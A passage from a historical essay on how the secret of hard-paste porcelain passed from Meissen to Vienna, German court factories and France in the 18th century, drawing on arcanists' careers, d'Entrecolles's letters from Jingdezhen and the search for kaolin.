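The paste also kept changing because the factory's clay changed. Busson suspects that the factory had kaolin from Passau and from Debrecen, in Hungary, by about 1719. Then Stöltzel brought in Schnorr's earth, and soon afterward Saxony banned its export. Du Paquier had to experiment again with clays from other places, although smugglers supplied some Saxon clay until about 1751. By 1760 the factory was mixing Passau clay with clays from Upper Hungary and Styria.

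The Vienna factory's earliest surviving paste recipes date from much later. The one for 1798 to 1801 consists of 400 parts Passau clay, 45 parts Hungarian clay, 25 parts Passau sand, 30 parts flint and 26¼ parts gypsum, which makes up 5 percent of the total. Alabaster, Meissen's original flux, is a form of gypsum, so Vienna was using that flux eighty years after the supposed break with Meissen's recipe, though in about a third of the proportion that Pabst von Ohain recorded.

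Some feldspar could have got into the paste by accident. Benjamin von Scholz, later the factory's director, wrote in 1819 that washing clay from Auerbach, near Passau, left a sand of pure feldspar, which workers ground and added to the paste. If du Paquier's clay was similar and his workers washed it less thoroughly, a chemist would find feldspar in the finished pots whatever recipe Stöltzel had followed.

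Even if Busson is right about the chemistry, Vienna still owed its porcelain to Meissen. Both he and Sturm-Bednarczyk suppose that Stöltzel found the feldspar paste during his trials in Vienna. Stöltzel could look for it because he had spent years at Meissen learning how a paste behaves in the fire. The list of ingredients may well have been new, as Sturm-Bednarczyk says, but the kiln drawings, the man who prepared the paste and, for a time, the clay all came from Meissen. Since any recipe had to change with the clay, a different compound is roughly what we should expect from a successful transfer of skill.

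Some knowledge may also have passed from Vienna to Meissen. In 1724 Stöltzel and a colleague, Johann Georg Schuberth, discovered a feldspar at Siebenlehn in Saxony. Grümayer reports that Meissen used it regularly in place of alabaster from 1733, and that this produced the standard European mixture of half kaolin, a quarter feldspar and a quarter quartz. Heimann dates Meissen's change to a feldspar-rich rock earlier, to about 1720, the year Stöltzel came home. If Stöltzel had already made feldspar porcelain in Vienna, Meissen may owe its lasting recipe to experiments that du Paquier paid for, and Stöltzel's return would have benefited Augustus even more than Höroldt's paintings suggest. This is a guess from the dates, and it depends on Busson being right about 1719.

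### Why the secret did not make du Paquier rich

Du Paquier was already trying to sell the factory in 1723. He asked the emperor for help and got an interest-bearing loan of 18,000 gulden from the city of Vienna. He also raised money through lotteries and shooting contests with porcelain as prizes.

Du Paquier had no king to cover his losses. The emperor admired porcelain but seldom ate from it, because Habsburg court etiquette called for silver at table, or gold on special occasions, and porcelain only for dessert. The nobility had more freedom to use it and made better customers. Du Paquier's taste probably added to his costs. Koja points out that he preferred elaborate single pieces to series production, which helped push the business deeply into debt.

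In 1744 Du Paquier sold the factory to the state under Empress Maria Theresa. The state paid 55,000 gulden for the business and its raw materials, settled the debts, and got rid of the old-fashioned stock in a lottery with 6,000 tickets. Du Paquier retired on a pension at the end of the year and died poor in the Bürgerspital, a charity hospital, on 27 December 1751. The factory did better under an owner that could afford to run it, and by about 1764 it had around 200 workers and eighteen high-temperature kilns.

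## How porcelain makers sold the recipe from court to court, 1746–1762

Other courts eventually sought Vienna's workers, just as du Paquier had sought Meissen's. The Metropolitan Museum of Art notes that the German factories founded in the 1740s and 1750s often got their expertise from people who had worked at Meissen or Vienna. But Meissen's first lasting German rival in white porcelain did not open until 1746, at Höchst, near Frankfurt, about twenty-seven years after Stöltzel got the Vienna factory working.

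### A fifty-year promise at Höchst

The founders of the Höchst factory took precautions against losing the secret. They were two Frankfurt merchants, Johann Christoph Göltz and his son-in-law Clarus, and a painter, Adam Friedrich von Löwenfinck, who had run away from Meissen in 1736. Zais sets out their terms in *Die kurmainzische Porzellan-Manufaktur zu Höchst*, an 1887 history based on the archives. Löwenfinck had to write down what he knew and hand it under seal to the Elector of Mainz, who could not use it until the factory's fifty-year concession ended. He also had to teach the two merchants. The partners agreed that anyone who left would be bought out and would not found a factory anywhere else for fifty years.

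The Elector expelled Löwenfinck from the factory in February 1749, after three years, when he had torn the seals off the storerooms and refused to hand over the takings. He went straight to Koblenz to found another factory with a kiln worker he had persuaded to join him. The clay there was no good, so he moved on to Strasbourg. His promise may have lapsed when the partnership ended, but in any case nobody seems to have enforced it.

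In November 1748, before Löwenfinck got to Strasbourg, the authorities in Mainz seized the luggage of his younger brother, who was on his way there. They found molds, a crucible and a large number of colors from Höchst. Löwenfinck's accusers said he had taken them from a locked room, along with a model of a kiln.

### Ringler's four factories

Joseph Jakob Ringler, born in 1730, learned porcelain making in Vienna. According to the Metropolitan Museum of Art, the Höchst factory began producing on a viable scale only after he arrived, probably around 1750. The factory had already reported a successful first firing in December 1746, and *Porzellan der europäischen Fabriken des 18. Jahrhunderts* (Schnorr von Carolsfeld, 1912) describes a few surviving early pieces, which have gray bodies and were often painted by Löwenfinck.

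Some of this early porcelain may not have needed a recipe. Göltz later said he had bought "Dresden paste" through Nuremberg and had enough left to make fine boxes for decades. If the paste came from Meissen, as its name suggests, someone there was selling the secret mixture ready-made.

Ringler's role at Strasbourg is less clear. Stein Collectors International says that he gained experience there, and he may have learned as much as he taught. Paul Anton Hannong, a local maker of faience (earthenware with a white tin glaze), had obtained the porcelain secret by about 1751, but Schnorr von Carolsfeld credits defectors from Meissen, a description that would fit Löwenfinck.

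Ringler's effect in Bavaria is clearer. The Elector had set up a factory at Neudeck, outside Munich, in 1747, and it later moved to Nymphenburg. The factory began regular production only in 1754, once Ringler had mastered the process, and it took another two years to paint the porcelain successfully in color.

Ludwigsburg, near Stuttgart, is the best-dated case. An engineer captain named Hacker started the factory in 1756, and Duke Carl Eugen of Württemberg took it over in April 1758. Several attempts to make porcelain failed before Ringler took charge, according to Ludwigsburg Residential Palace's *The porcelain factory*. He arrived in February 1759, and Flach writes in *Ludwigsburger Keramik-Maler* that preparations for production began only then. In April a decision was made to move the factory to another site, where a kiln had to be built and tested. Flach therefore doubts that the factory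 made acceptable porcelain before the end of September, and thinks it may have taken until 1760. It had no painters in 1758, four in 1759 and thirty-eight in 1760, so it was probably producing a good deal of porcelain by then.

Ringler could do little about the clay. The local clay was useless, so the factory brought in kaolin from near Passau. Even in the factory's best years, the porcelain was sometimes a dirty gray.

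Ringler stayed at Ludwigsburg for more than forty years. A porcelain portrait from the 1760s shows him elegantly dressed, and Watzl, in *Porträtminiatur Joseph Jacob Ringler*, thinks he looks well aware that the factory could not do without him. Carl Eugen had given him rank and a factory to run, which seems to have kept him there more effectively than captivity kept Böttger. He may also have been getting fewer offers, since by 1759 courts had more arcanists to choose from.

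Two popular stories about Ringler are best treated as legend. In one, he got the secret in Vienna by courting the director's daughter. In the other, workers at Höchst later got him drunk and copied the notes he carried. The Höchst records do contain an accusation of drunkenness, but it is against Johann Benckgraff.

### Benckgraff's arrest and his month at Fürstenberg

Benckgraff was director at Höchst by 1752, and Zais thinks he had probably come from Vienna. In April 1753 he was under arrest, first in the castle and then in the town hall because he had fallen ill. Göltz accused him of threatening the bookkeeper and the workers when drunk, and of beating a painter so badly that the man fled the town. Göltz was not a neutral witness, because he wanted damages and wanted Benckgraff to hand over the arcanum.

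The more serious accusation was that Benckgraff had been dealing with rivals. After he moved out of the factory, someone found a letter to him from Wegely, a Berlin firm that had started making porcelain in 1751. According to Göltz, the letter showed that Benckgraff had long been negotiating with Wegely and had known it was luring workers away from Höchst during the autumn fair of 1752. It also showed that he had sent Berlin a small barrel of clay, some fine paste and a model of the kiln.

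Benckgraff's answers were not very convincing. He first said that he had given the kiln model to his son-in-law, the painter Johannes Zeschinger, and later that his daughter had smashed it. He swore that the clay came from Passau, not Höchst, and that he had sent Berlin only a few shards and no paste. But he admitted that Duke Carl of Brunswick had offered him a post as mining councillor at 1,200 gulden a year, and that Brunswick had given him a present of 2,000 gulden for various arcana.

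Officials in Mainz took Benckgraff's side. He had already given the Elector his secret under seal, and they thought it unreasonable of Göltz to demand a recipe that he claimed to know himself. They thought Benckgraff deserved punishment only over the kiln model, and that the rest was unproven. The Duke of Brunswick asked for Benckgraff's release and got it.

Benckgraff reached Fürstenberg, the Duke's factory on the Weser, on 6 May 1753 and died there on 7 June, but the factory still managed to make porcelain. According to the Cleveland Museum of Art's *Fürstenberg Porcelain Factory* (2021), it had existed since 1747 but produced no porcelain until 1753, after it hired Benckgraff, Zeschinger and the modeler Simon Feilner, all from Höchst. So the Duke had hired a small team, and he had paid for some of the secrets before Benckgraff arrived.

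Benckgraff said at Höchst that he had written down his arcanum and given it to Zeschinger as a wedding present, but that Zeschinger could not make porcelain from it because he knew no chemistry or metallurgy. Benckgraff stood accused and had a motive to say this, but Fürstenberg's early wares suggest that he was right about the difficulty. Schnorr von Carolsfeld describes a grayish or yellowish body, a glaze full of bubbles and black specks, and frequent warping and fire cracks. He suspects that the factory covered its dishes in relief ornament partly to hide the faults. The Duke had porcelain within months, but it was not consistently good until the factory's best period began around 1770, some seventeen years later.

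### Why one sale led to another

An arcanist still knew the secret after he sold it, so Benckgraff could deal with Berlin and Brunswick at the same time, and he was rumored to be talking to Copenhagen too. Each factory that bought the secret had to teach it to its own staff, some of whom could leave in turn. Feilner, for example, left Fürstenberg for Frankenthal, in the Palatinate, in 1770.

Recruiters made little effort to hide. In February 1749 officials of a factory at Hanau came to Höchst to hire workers. A painter and a kiln builder went to Frankfurt to hear their terms, then decided to stay at Höchst. In December 1759 a new factory at Arnhem advertised in a Frankfurt newspaper for turners and painters, offering a good salary and travel expenses to anyone who applied by January.

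The prices below are in gulden, with thalers converted at the rate used at Höchst, one and a half gulden to the thaler.

| Payment | Gulden |
|---|---|
| Löwenfinck to a man named Ernst for color recipes, according to one witness | 50 |
| Du Paquier to Tiemann for drawings of the Meissen kilns, 1718 | 75 |
| Du Paquier's offer to Stöltzel, besides lodging and a carriage | 1,500 |
| Brunswick's present to Benckgraff for arcana, by 1753 | 2,000 |
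| Benckgraff's proposed salary at Brunswick, per year | 1,200 |
| A manager at Höchst, per year, in an economy budget of 1756 | 360 |
| A kiln worker at Höchst, per year, in the same budget | 180 |

Benckgraff's present was worth more than five years of the manager's pay set out in the Höchst budget, and he could hope for something similar from the next court. The sum was small for a ruler. In 1756 the Elector Palatine ordered porcelain worth 25,000 gulden from his new factory at Frankenthal, more than twelve times what Brunswick had paid for Benckgraff's secrets.

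The buyers' main risk was that they couldn't tell who knew the arcanum. In 1758 a man from Frankfurt named Mosel offered the Elector of Mainz a secret he said came from Meissen. The next year Höchst had a director named Stattmayer, who turned out after six months to be incapable. A buyer could ask for a sample, and the Mainz cathedral chapter had approved the Höchst privilege only after Löwenfinck made a good one. But a sample proved little if the candidate could buy Dresden paste in Nuremberg.

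### Frankenthal puts the arcanum in a case

Hannong failed to sell his secret to the French royal factory, whose monopoly then forced him to stop making porcelain in Strasbourg. In May 1755 the Elector Palatine, Carl Theodor, let him make it at Frankenthal and banned imports of foreign porcelain. Hannong's son Karl brought clay, molds and trained workers from Strasbourg. According to Wietor's *Carl Theodor und Frankenthal* (2023), they could start at once in an empty dragoon barracks. Within a year they were making painted figures. None of Ringler's moves had worked as quickly, probably because he did not bring a workshop with him.

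By 1761 the factory was in trouble because customers hadn't paid their bills and its marketing was poor. One of its technical officials said it had consumption "with fat red cheeks." Carl Theodor bought the factory in 1762 from Karl's younger brother, Joseph Adam Hannong, and paid for the arcanum separately. The separate payment was sensible because Hannong was going back to Alsace and could have taken the secret with him. The new director, Adam Bergdoll, had been a molder and bookkeeper at Höchst. Schnorr von Carolsfeld thinks many of the Hannongs' figures improved when Bergdoll's workers remade them, because the workers could avoid the old faults in the paste and glaze.

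Bergdoll and Feilner left a record of what they knew. The Bayerisches Nationalmuseum's *Arcanum case of the Frankenthal Porcelain Factory* describes a case 43 centimeters wide that contains samples of kaolin, quartz and feldspar, and of the factory's colors from around 1770. Six drawings from 1765 accompany the samples. Three show a machine for grinding the paste and three show kilns.

An owner with this case could have replaced his arcanist more easily than du Paquier could have with Tiemann's drawings alone, because a potter could compare a new delivery of clay with the Frankenthal samples. Nobody could learn to judge a kiln's fire from the samples, but nobody ever had to rely on them alone. Around 1800, after the Frankenthal factory closed, the case went to the authority in Munich in charge of the Nymphenburg factory, which had been making porcelain since Ringler's time.

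### How many factories had the secret?

By 1760 Europe had around thirty porcelain factories, but most made soft-paste porcelain, a glassy imitation without kaolin that sudden heat easily damaged. At least seven made hard paste: Meissen, Vienna, Höchst, Neudeck, Fürstenberg, Frankenthal and Ludwigsburg. Wegely's factory in Berlin had closed in 1757, and a second Berlin factory opened in 1761.

The number of factories grew much faster after that. Schnorr von Carolsfeld's survey of the eighteenth century covers Vienna and twenty German factories, counting the two in Berlin separately. All of them made hard paste. Sèvres, the French royal factory, began making it around 1770. Höchst stopped work in 1796 and Frankenthal in 1799.

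Zais probably oversimplifies in tracing every one of these factories back to Meissen. Gotthelf Greiner, a glassmaker in the hills of Thuringia, worked with his cousin for years before they found out how to make porcelain, and historians generally accept that they did so independently of Meissen. Greiner and his sons were involved in several of the Thuringian factories. Even if Meissen had kept all its workers, it would have had German competitors by the 1760s.

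Many of the new factories were poor businesses. Göltz had borrowed 20,000 gulden from the Mainz pawn office against the factory, and he was bankrupt by 1756. At an auction in Mainz in 1760, Höchst porcelain and faience valued at 700 gulden sold for only 300. Ludwigsburg employed 154 people in 1766, but only 81 within a year of the court's return to Stuttgart.

### What Meissen lost

Factories that could barely support themselves still hurt Meissen, because their owners could ban or tax imported porcelain. In 1755 Carl Theodor banned porcelain imports into the Palatinate, including Meissen's. In the mid-1760s, planners at Höchst wanted import duties of 12 percent on French porcelain, 10 percent on Dresden and Dutch, and 8 percent on the rest. Prussia and Austria later banned foreign porcelain, while Britain, France and Russia taxed it heavily. Meissen's output fell considerably in the last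 decades of the century.

Prussian troops occupied Meissen in 1756, during the Seven Years' War, and Frederick II moved some of the factory's artisans to Berlin. Frankenthal hired Meissen workers in 1757, perhaps because of the occupation. No oath or divided recipe could have prevented this, because the enemy controlled the factory.

Meissen did keep its name and its crossed-swords mark. It had introduced the mark in the early 1720s and used it consistently from 1731, and arcanists who left could not take the right to use it with them. The other factories had their own marks, such as the wheel of Mainz at Höchst and the Palatine lion at Frankenthal. It is hard to say how many sales the mark protected, and Meissen's own painters often drew it carelessly. But rivals still treated Meissen as the model. Fürstenberg obtained examples from there in 1757, Frankenthal imitated one of its relief patterns,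 and the Duke of Württemberg lent his modelers Meissen pieces from his collection.

Meissen thus remained Europe's leading porcelain factory for about forty years after Vienna learned to make hard paste. In the 1760s it lost the lead in fashion to Sèvres, which was still making soft paste and so had overtaken Meissen without the arcanum. Schnorr von Carolsfeld writes that Sèvres had an extraordinarily strong influence on the hard-paste factories in the second half of the century, helped by brilliant colors that hard paste could not match.

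## The Jesuit letters and the French search for hard porcelain

Sèvres kept to soft paste for so long mainly because it had no French kaolin, even though a description of how to make hard paste was available. The Jesuit François Xavier d'Entrecolles had described the Chinese method in a letter of 1 September 1712, and he sent additions and corrections on 25 January 1722. Both letters were published. Samples, a chemist and a recipe from a German factory followed, but France had no regular production of hard paste until the end of the 1760s.

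### What d'Entrecolles learned at Jingdezhen

D'Entrecolles went to China in 1698 and later looked after converts at Jingdezhen, the town that made nearly all the porcelain Europeans bought. Many of the converts worked in the trade, he writes in *The First Letter from Père d'Entrecolles*. He questioned them and the merchants, watched the work himself, and checked what he heard against Chinese books, including the printed annals of the district.

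The potters made their paste from two materials, petuntse and kaolin. Jingdezhen had neither, so both came down the river by boat as small bricks. Petuntse was a hard rock that served as the flux. Workers broke it with hammers, pounded it to powder, stirred it into water and skimmed off the fine cream, which they dried and cut up for sale. Kaolin came from deep mines and needed less preparation. A merchant laughed as he told d'Entrecolles about some Europeans who had taken petuntse home without kaolin and failed to make porcelain. He said they had wanted "a body in which the flesh would be supported without bones."

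The potters mixed equal parts of kaolin and petuntse for the best porcelain, four parts of kaolin to six of petuntse for medium quality, and one to three for the poorest.

The glaze combined two liquids, one made from a similar ground rock and the other from lime and fern ash. To make the ash, workers burned alternate layers of slaked lime and dry fern, and repeated this at least five or six times. The best glaze had ten parts of the rock liquid to one of the ash liquid, though thrifty makers went as low as three to one. The two liquids had to be equally thick, so a worker dipped little blocks of petuntse into each and compared how much they picked up.

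One man threw a cup on the wheel, a second set its base, a third pressed it onto a mold, and a fourth scraped it thin. One painter painted only the colored ring near the rim, while others outlined flowers or filled them in. D'Entrecolles heard that seventy workers handled each piece, and he believed it because of what he had seen.

The kilns were twelve feet high and nearly twenty-four feet long. Workers put the porcelain in protective clay cases called saggars, stacked them in the kiln, and warmed it for a day and a night. Two men then took turns throwing in wood, usually 180 loads. A firing rarely succeeded completely, and sometimes the heat fused the porcelain and saggars into a solid lump. D'Entrecolles estimated that a hundred men were ruined for each one who got rich.

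### What a European potter would still have lacked

A potter in France could have learned from this that porcelain needed two minerals, how to purify them and roughly how much of each to use, but not where to find them. D'Entrecolles described kaolin by its appearance, and the only European equivalent he suggested was the white earth of Malta, which was poor advice because Malta is mostly limestone.

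He may also have misunderstood some of what he heard. Nilsson, who introduces a translation in *Letters of Père d'Entrecolles* (2007), doubts that d'Entrecolles fully grasped the potters' technical terms. When Nilsson tried to trace the details in Jingdezhen in 1992, he found that people who didn't know an answer told him what they thought rather than admit it. D'Entrecolles's informants may have done the same. Some collectors suspect that d'Entrecolles swapped the names of the two minerals. This would make no difference to the best porcelain, which used equal parts of each, but anyone who reversed the one-to-three mixture would have had a very different paste.

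The firing instructions were the least reliable part. In 1712 d'Entrecolles wrote that a worker could tell the porcelain was ready when its colors stood out brightly. By 1722 he had learned that nobody can distinguish the colors until the piece cools. He now gave better signs for the large kilns, such as a flame that had turned from red to whitish, glowing gravel on the kiln floor, and a trial piece that looked right once it was cold. He had also written that a red glaze contained a color made from iron sulfate, when it actually contained copper. In 1722 he still could not give the quantities, because the people who knew them kept them secret.

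D'Entrecolles knew of two cases in which moving the workers had not been enough to transfer the craft. Some Jingdezhen potters had taken their materials to coastal Fujian, hoping to profit from the European trade there, but they could not make their porcelain. The Kangxi emperor had brought potters to Beijing with everything they used, and they failed too. Stöltzel did much better in Vienna with a supply of Saxon clay. The division of labor may help explain the difference, since a Jingdezhen worker knew one step out of dozens, while Stöltzel had worked his way up through the whole process. But d'Entrecolles suspected that politics contributed to the failure in Beijing, and potters whom the emperor had uprooted may not have wanted to succeed.

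### Was he a spy?

D'Entrecolles addressed the 1712 letter to Father Orry, treasurer of the Jesuit missions to China and India. According to Nilsson, the porcelain letters first appeared in two learned periodicals, the *Mémoires de Trévoux* and the *Journal des savants*. The Jesuits also printed them in their own series, *Lettres édifiantes et curieuses*. The 1722 letter cites pages of the series' twelfth volume, so the 1712 letter must have been in print by then. The Jesuit Jean-Baptiste Du Halde republished them in 1735, and doc.surf's *Francois Xavier d'Entrecolles* dates the English editions to 1736 or 1738.

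The historian Robert Finlay believes that d'Entrecolles's superiors sent him to Jingdezhen "on a mission of industrial espionage." Atlas Obscura's *One of the Earliest Industrial Spies Was a French Missionary*, which quotes him, adds that many trade secrets there stayed within families. Finlay also reports that the superiors found the 1712 letter insufficient, and that d'Entrecolles then sent the second letter and some samples. D'Entrecolles certainly expected Europeans to try to copy the process. In 1722 he suggested that potters without bamboo use willow charcoal, and that those without kaolin use a soapy stone called *hoa-che*.

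He described his purpose more innocently, writing that he had visited Jingdezhen for the spiritual needs of his converts and that a detailed description "should be of some use in Europe." He ended both letters with requests for prayers and hints that the mission could use more money for catechists. Broomhall, in *Such fragile jewels*, treats porcelain in his letters as part of the missionary endeavor, and he may well have wanted to please his superiors, help French industry and raise funds for his church.

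"Espionage" describes d'Entrecolles's aim better than his method, since he did not hide who he was and counted the mandarin of Jingdezhen as a friend. One of his main sources was a printed local history. The town made strangers spend the night on their boats or with a friend who vouched for them, but he thought this was to prevent robbery. His letters give no sign that his converts had been sworn to secrecy, as the workers at Meissen had. But refusing their priest can't have been easy, and they may not have known that he would publish their answers.

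Officials in China also asked him to obtain new European designs that they could present to the emperor. His converts begged him not to, because the officials had workers beaten before accepting that a design was impossible.

### Did the letters start the Vienna factory?

It is very unlikely that d'Entrecolles's conversations with the converts had, by 1718, "provided enough details to establish a rival porcelain business in Vienna," although the American Ceramic Society has published a popular account that says so. The 1722 letter cannot have helped, because it came almost four years after du Paquier received his privilege and about three years after his factory first made hard paste.

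The 1712 letter, at least, was early enough for du Paquier to use. D'Entrecolles wrote it more than five years before the privilege, and du Paquier may have been able to read it in print. But if he thought it was sufficient, it is hard to explain why he went to such trouble to recruit Hunger, Tiemann and Stöltzel. The Gardiner Museum's *Austrian Porcelain* says he got the secret and key staff from Meissen "through stealth and bribery" to avoid long and expensive experiments.

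The letter could still have given him a hint. If Busson was right that the early Vienna paste contained feldspar, its flux was a ground rock, which is closer to petuntse than to Meissen's alabaster. Someone who had read d'Entrecolles would have had a reason to try such a rock. Stöltzel could also have found feldspar by testing whatever minerals he could get, as arcanists did everywhere, without anyone in Vienna having read the letter.

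Meissen itself owed the letters nothing, since the breakthrough there came in 1708.

### Réaumur tests the Chinese minerals

The letters had a clearer effect in France, where the naturalist René-Antoine Ferchault de Réaumur took up the problem at the Academy of Sciences. He published his general theory in 1727, in the memoir *Idée générale des différentes manières dont on peut faire de la porcelaine*. *Porcelain*, an old *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article, describes Réaumur's experiments and draws on the later work of the chemist Pierre-Joseph Macquer.

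Réaumur broke pieces of Japanese, Saxon and French porcelain to compare their texture, then heated them intensely. The Japanese porcelain was unchanged, but all the European pieces melted. He concluded that there were two ways to make a half-glassy ware. A potter could take a mixture that would eventually melt completely and stop heating it before it did, which is how French soft paste was made. Or he could combine a material that melts with one that does not, and the result would survive a second, hotter firing.

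He then tested the minerals that d'Entrecolles had sent. The petuntse melted with nothing added, while the kaolin showed no sign of melting. When he mixed the two, formed the mixture into cakes and baked them, he got porcelain like that made in China. This confirmed the principle of hard paste, and he hoped to find the same minerals in France.

Réaumur mistook the kaolin for finely powdered talc. The *Britannica* article points out that it could not have been talc, because Chinese pots carry the marks of the potter's wheel, and only clay is sticky enough to throw. D'Entrecolles may have contributed to the mistake. He had described glittering particles in kaolin, which were probably mica, and his 1722 letter recommended the soapy *hoa-che* as a replacement. A Frenchman looking for a kind of talc could easily have ignored a deposit of good white clay.

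Réaumur also thought that Saxon porcelain was the meltable kind. He may have tested an early or untypical piece, since Macquer later found that Saxon porcelain withstood at least as much heat as the best Japanese porcelain. As long as Réaumur's view prevailed, French readers had little reason to think they needed to learn anything from Meissen.

By the time of his *Second mémoire sur la porcelaine* (1729), Réaumur was looking for substitutes for petuntse. He proposed mixing French stones with salts that would make them melt, or using ready-made glass. He later changed his approach, and his *Art de faire une nouvelle espèce de porcelaine* (1739) explained a simple process for turning glass objects into a sort of porcelain. He had started with the Chinese account and materials, but never made hard paste from French materials.

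### A recipe without enough clay

The royal factory, founded at Vincennes around 1740 and moved to Sèvres in 1756, did very well selling soft-paste porcelain, which probably made the search for hard paste less urgent. Soft paste was awkward to work with, however. The makers melted sand with salt, saltpeter, alum, soda and gypsum, ground the glassy result, and mixed it with chalk and a pale marl. The paste had so little clay that they added soap and glue to hold it together.

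Macquer began working on hard paste for Sèvres in 1757. His first notebook records 666 numbered experiments by 1760, and the numbering in the next reaches 1,101 in 1761. The factory's furnace chief, Robert Millot, said he had witnessed at least 1,500 tests in Macquer's laboratory and carried out more than 1,200 others himself. Meissen's inventors had also worked by trial and error, but they had found a suitable white clay fairly early.

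While Macquer was at work, Sèvres also bought the secret from Pierre-Antoine Hannong. The royal monopoly had driven Hannong's father from Strasbourg to Frankenthal. Maggetti's *Paul-Louis Cyfflé's (1724–1806) search for porcelain* dates the sale to 1 September 1763, when Hannong was about twenty-four, though other accounts give 1761. Besides the recipe, Hannong brought Sèvres workmen, equipment and clays from Germany.

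It is uncertain how much porcelain Sèvres made with Hannong's help. A timeline in *Paul-Louis Cyfflé's (1724–1806) Terre de Lorraine*, by Maggetti, Rosen and colleagues, has Sèvres producing hard paste after the sale. In his later paper, Maggetti writes that production did not seriously start until French kaolin was discovered in 1768. Both could be true if the factory made some pieces from Hannong's imported clay and then had no regular supply.

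Imported clay could support a factory. The Niderviller factory, in Lorraine, began making hard-paste porcelain in 1759 with kaolin from Passau and craftsmen from Strasbourg and Saxony, and by 1764 it had a shop in Strasbourg. Sèvres could presumably have bought clay from Passau too, but the king's factory may not have wanted to depend on a foreign supplier. Vienna had already run into trouble when Saxony banned clay exports.

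There was also kaolin near Alençon, in Normandy, where the naturalist Jean-Étienne Guettard had found a white clay full of mica. For his flux he used a hard, quartz-rich stone that the town used to pave its streets. Guettard and the Duke of Orléans were experimenting with these materials by 1751. In January of that year Guettard deposited a sealed note at the Academy, a common way to prove that a discovery was one's own without revealing it. He did not announce his findings publicly until November 1765. A member of Macquer's own academy had kept quiet about a French source of kaolin for nearly fifteen years, including eight in which Macquer was looking for a way to make hard paste.

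The Alençon clay might not have satisfied Sèvres anyway. In 1766 the Count de Lauraguais, who was disputing the discovery with Guettard, showed the Academy his own porcelain. Its examiners thought it was closer than any other French porcelain to Chinese and Japanese ware in solidity, texture and resistance to melting. But it was less white and lustrous than the old Japanese ware, and the royal factory would have had trouble selling gray porcelain to customers used to its soft paste.

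In July 1766 Macquer deposited his own sealed recipe, with two saucers and three small cups as proof. He noted that any really pure white clay could replace the one he had used. So he had a working recipe two years before he had the right clay. No one can say whether he would have developed it without Hannong's visit.

### Kaolin near Limoges

The clay was found in 1768 near Saint-Yrieix-la-Perche, 26 kilometers south of Limoges. The Manufacture de Sèvres' *A Royal Manufactory* credits the discovery to Macquer and Millot. Maggetti dates Sèvres' introduction of hard paste to 1769, while Klein dates Macquer's success to 1768.

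The table counts the years from each event to 1769.

| Year | What arrived or began | Years until 1769 |
|---|---|---|
| 1712 | D'Entrecolles's first letter | 57 |
| 1722 | His second letter | 47 |
| 1727 | Réaumur's first memoir on porcelain | 42 |
| 1751 | Guettard's experiments with Alençon clay (under way by this year) | 18 |
| 1757 | Macquer's experiments for Sèvres | 12 |
| 1761 or 1763 | Hannong's sale of the recipe | 8 or 6 |
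| 1768 | Kaolin near Limoges | 1 |

The intervals get shorter partly because each person could build on earlier work. When the kaolin appeared, Macquer had the letters, Réaumur's theory and Hannong's recipe, while Réaumur had had only the letters and a few samples. The long intervals at the top also include years in which nobody in France was trying very hard, so they do not mean that a written description takes fifty-seven years to use.

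Still, the kaolin made an immediate difference that nothing else had. Maggetti reports that the early hard paste at Sèvres was 70 percent kaolin-rich clay, 12 percent coarse sandy kaolin, 9.2 percent sand washed out of kaolin, 5.3 percent sand from Aumont, north of Paris, and 3.5 percent lime. The first three came from raw kaolin, so about 91 percent of the paste depended on having a deposit like the one at Saint-Yrieix. Even then, the factory tested more than 200 recipes between 1768 and 1780.

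This makes the French delay weaker evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge than it first appears. Collins's laser builders could buy every part they needed, but those who had only written instructions still failed. Réaumur and Macquer, by contrast, lacked a mineral, which they could not have obtained through more practice at the kiln.

Limoges had the best porcelain clay in France, but until the Revolution it supported only one small factory. According to the City of Limoges, the first porcelain factories struggled to control kilns at 1,400 °C. The local clay for saggars was also much worse than the clay that Paris makers used, so many pieces failed in the kiln. When the engineer François Alluaud took over the Limoges factory in 1787, nineteen years after kaolin was discovered nearby, he complained that his predecessor, a merchant, had entirely neglected this fault.

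The Comte de Milly published a treatise on making porcelain in 1771, sixty-one years after Augustus founded Meissen, and Maggetti considers this the end of the hard-paste secret. The French government also gradually relaxed the restrictions that protected Sèvres. Between 1773 and 1784, twelve small workshops made hard paste in Paris alone, some under the protection of members of the royal family. They could get both French kaolin and a printed manual.

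### English readers of the letters

William Cookworthy, an apothecary in Plymouth, used the published account of the Chinese process to look for the same materials in England. He found them in Cornwall and took out a patent in 1768, the year of the discovery near Limoges. Liao cites him as proof that Britain, too, could find working substitutes for the Chinese minerals. Cookworthy is a better example of the letters' influence than du Paquier because he used what they could provide, a description of what to look for. But his patent came about thirty years after the first English editions, and he had to find the minerals himself.

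The potter Josiah Wedgwood copied d'Entrecolles's passage on the division of labor at Jingdezhen into his commonplace book, Atlas Obscura reports, and years later assigned separate workers in his own factory to model, mold, paint and fire the clay. He could adopt this part of the Chinese method without finding any kaolin. Finlay credits the potters of Jingdezhen with a share in the industrial revolution because of their influence on Wedgwood, which may be generous, since Wedgwood could have seen specialized workers closer to home.

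## Moving recipes from people to written records: Meissen in 1731 and Berlin from 1787

According to Klein's *Chemical Experts at the Royal Prussian Porcelain Manufactory* (2013), the Comte de Milly's manual of 1771 described porcelain making at Ludwigsburg, where he had watched it in the early 1760s. A German translation came out in 1774, so anyone who read German could learn the general method from a book. But in 1787 the directors of the royal factory in Berlin still did not have their own factory's recipes, which the arcanists held and treated as personal property.

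Klein suggests that this attitude owed something to alchemy, whose practitioners believed that only people with unusual gifts could know nature's secrets. She admits that she has no direct evidence, because the arcanists did not publish their ideas. Money seems enough to explain the attitude, since an arcanist who owned his recipes could sell them, as Benckgraff did to Brunswick, and his employer could not easily dismiss him.

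### Recipes for the French

In 1731 Meissen's board discovered that one of its arcanists had apparently passed some of his recipes to "the French." Klein does not name him or say who received them. The obvious suspects for receiving them are Count Karl Heinrich von Hoym, the minister who ran the factory, and Rodolphe Lemaire, a Paris dealer, because a fraud of theirs collapsed that year.

Hoym was the Saxon ambassador in France until Augustus called him home in 1728, according to *Huon Mallalieu tells the tale of an 18th century fraud*. Lemaire wanted porcelain in the Kakiemon style, which was popular in Paris but no longer made in Japan, so from 1729 he ordered exact copies from Meissen. Weber, in *Copying and Competition*, thinks Lemaire obviously planned to sell them as Japanese, since he asked the factory to leave off its crossed-swords mark.

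Augustus ordered the swords mark put on every piece. Lemaire still got copies with the mark painted in enamel over the glaze, where it would come off. One Paris dealer scraped the marks off with a diamond and fooled a marshal, a duke and several other collectors. Mallalieu says Lemaire took 2,500 pieces and Hoym kept another 1,800.

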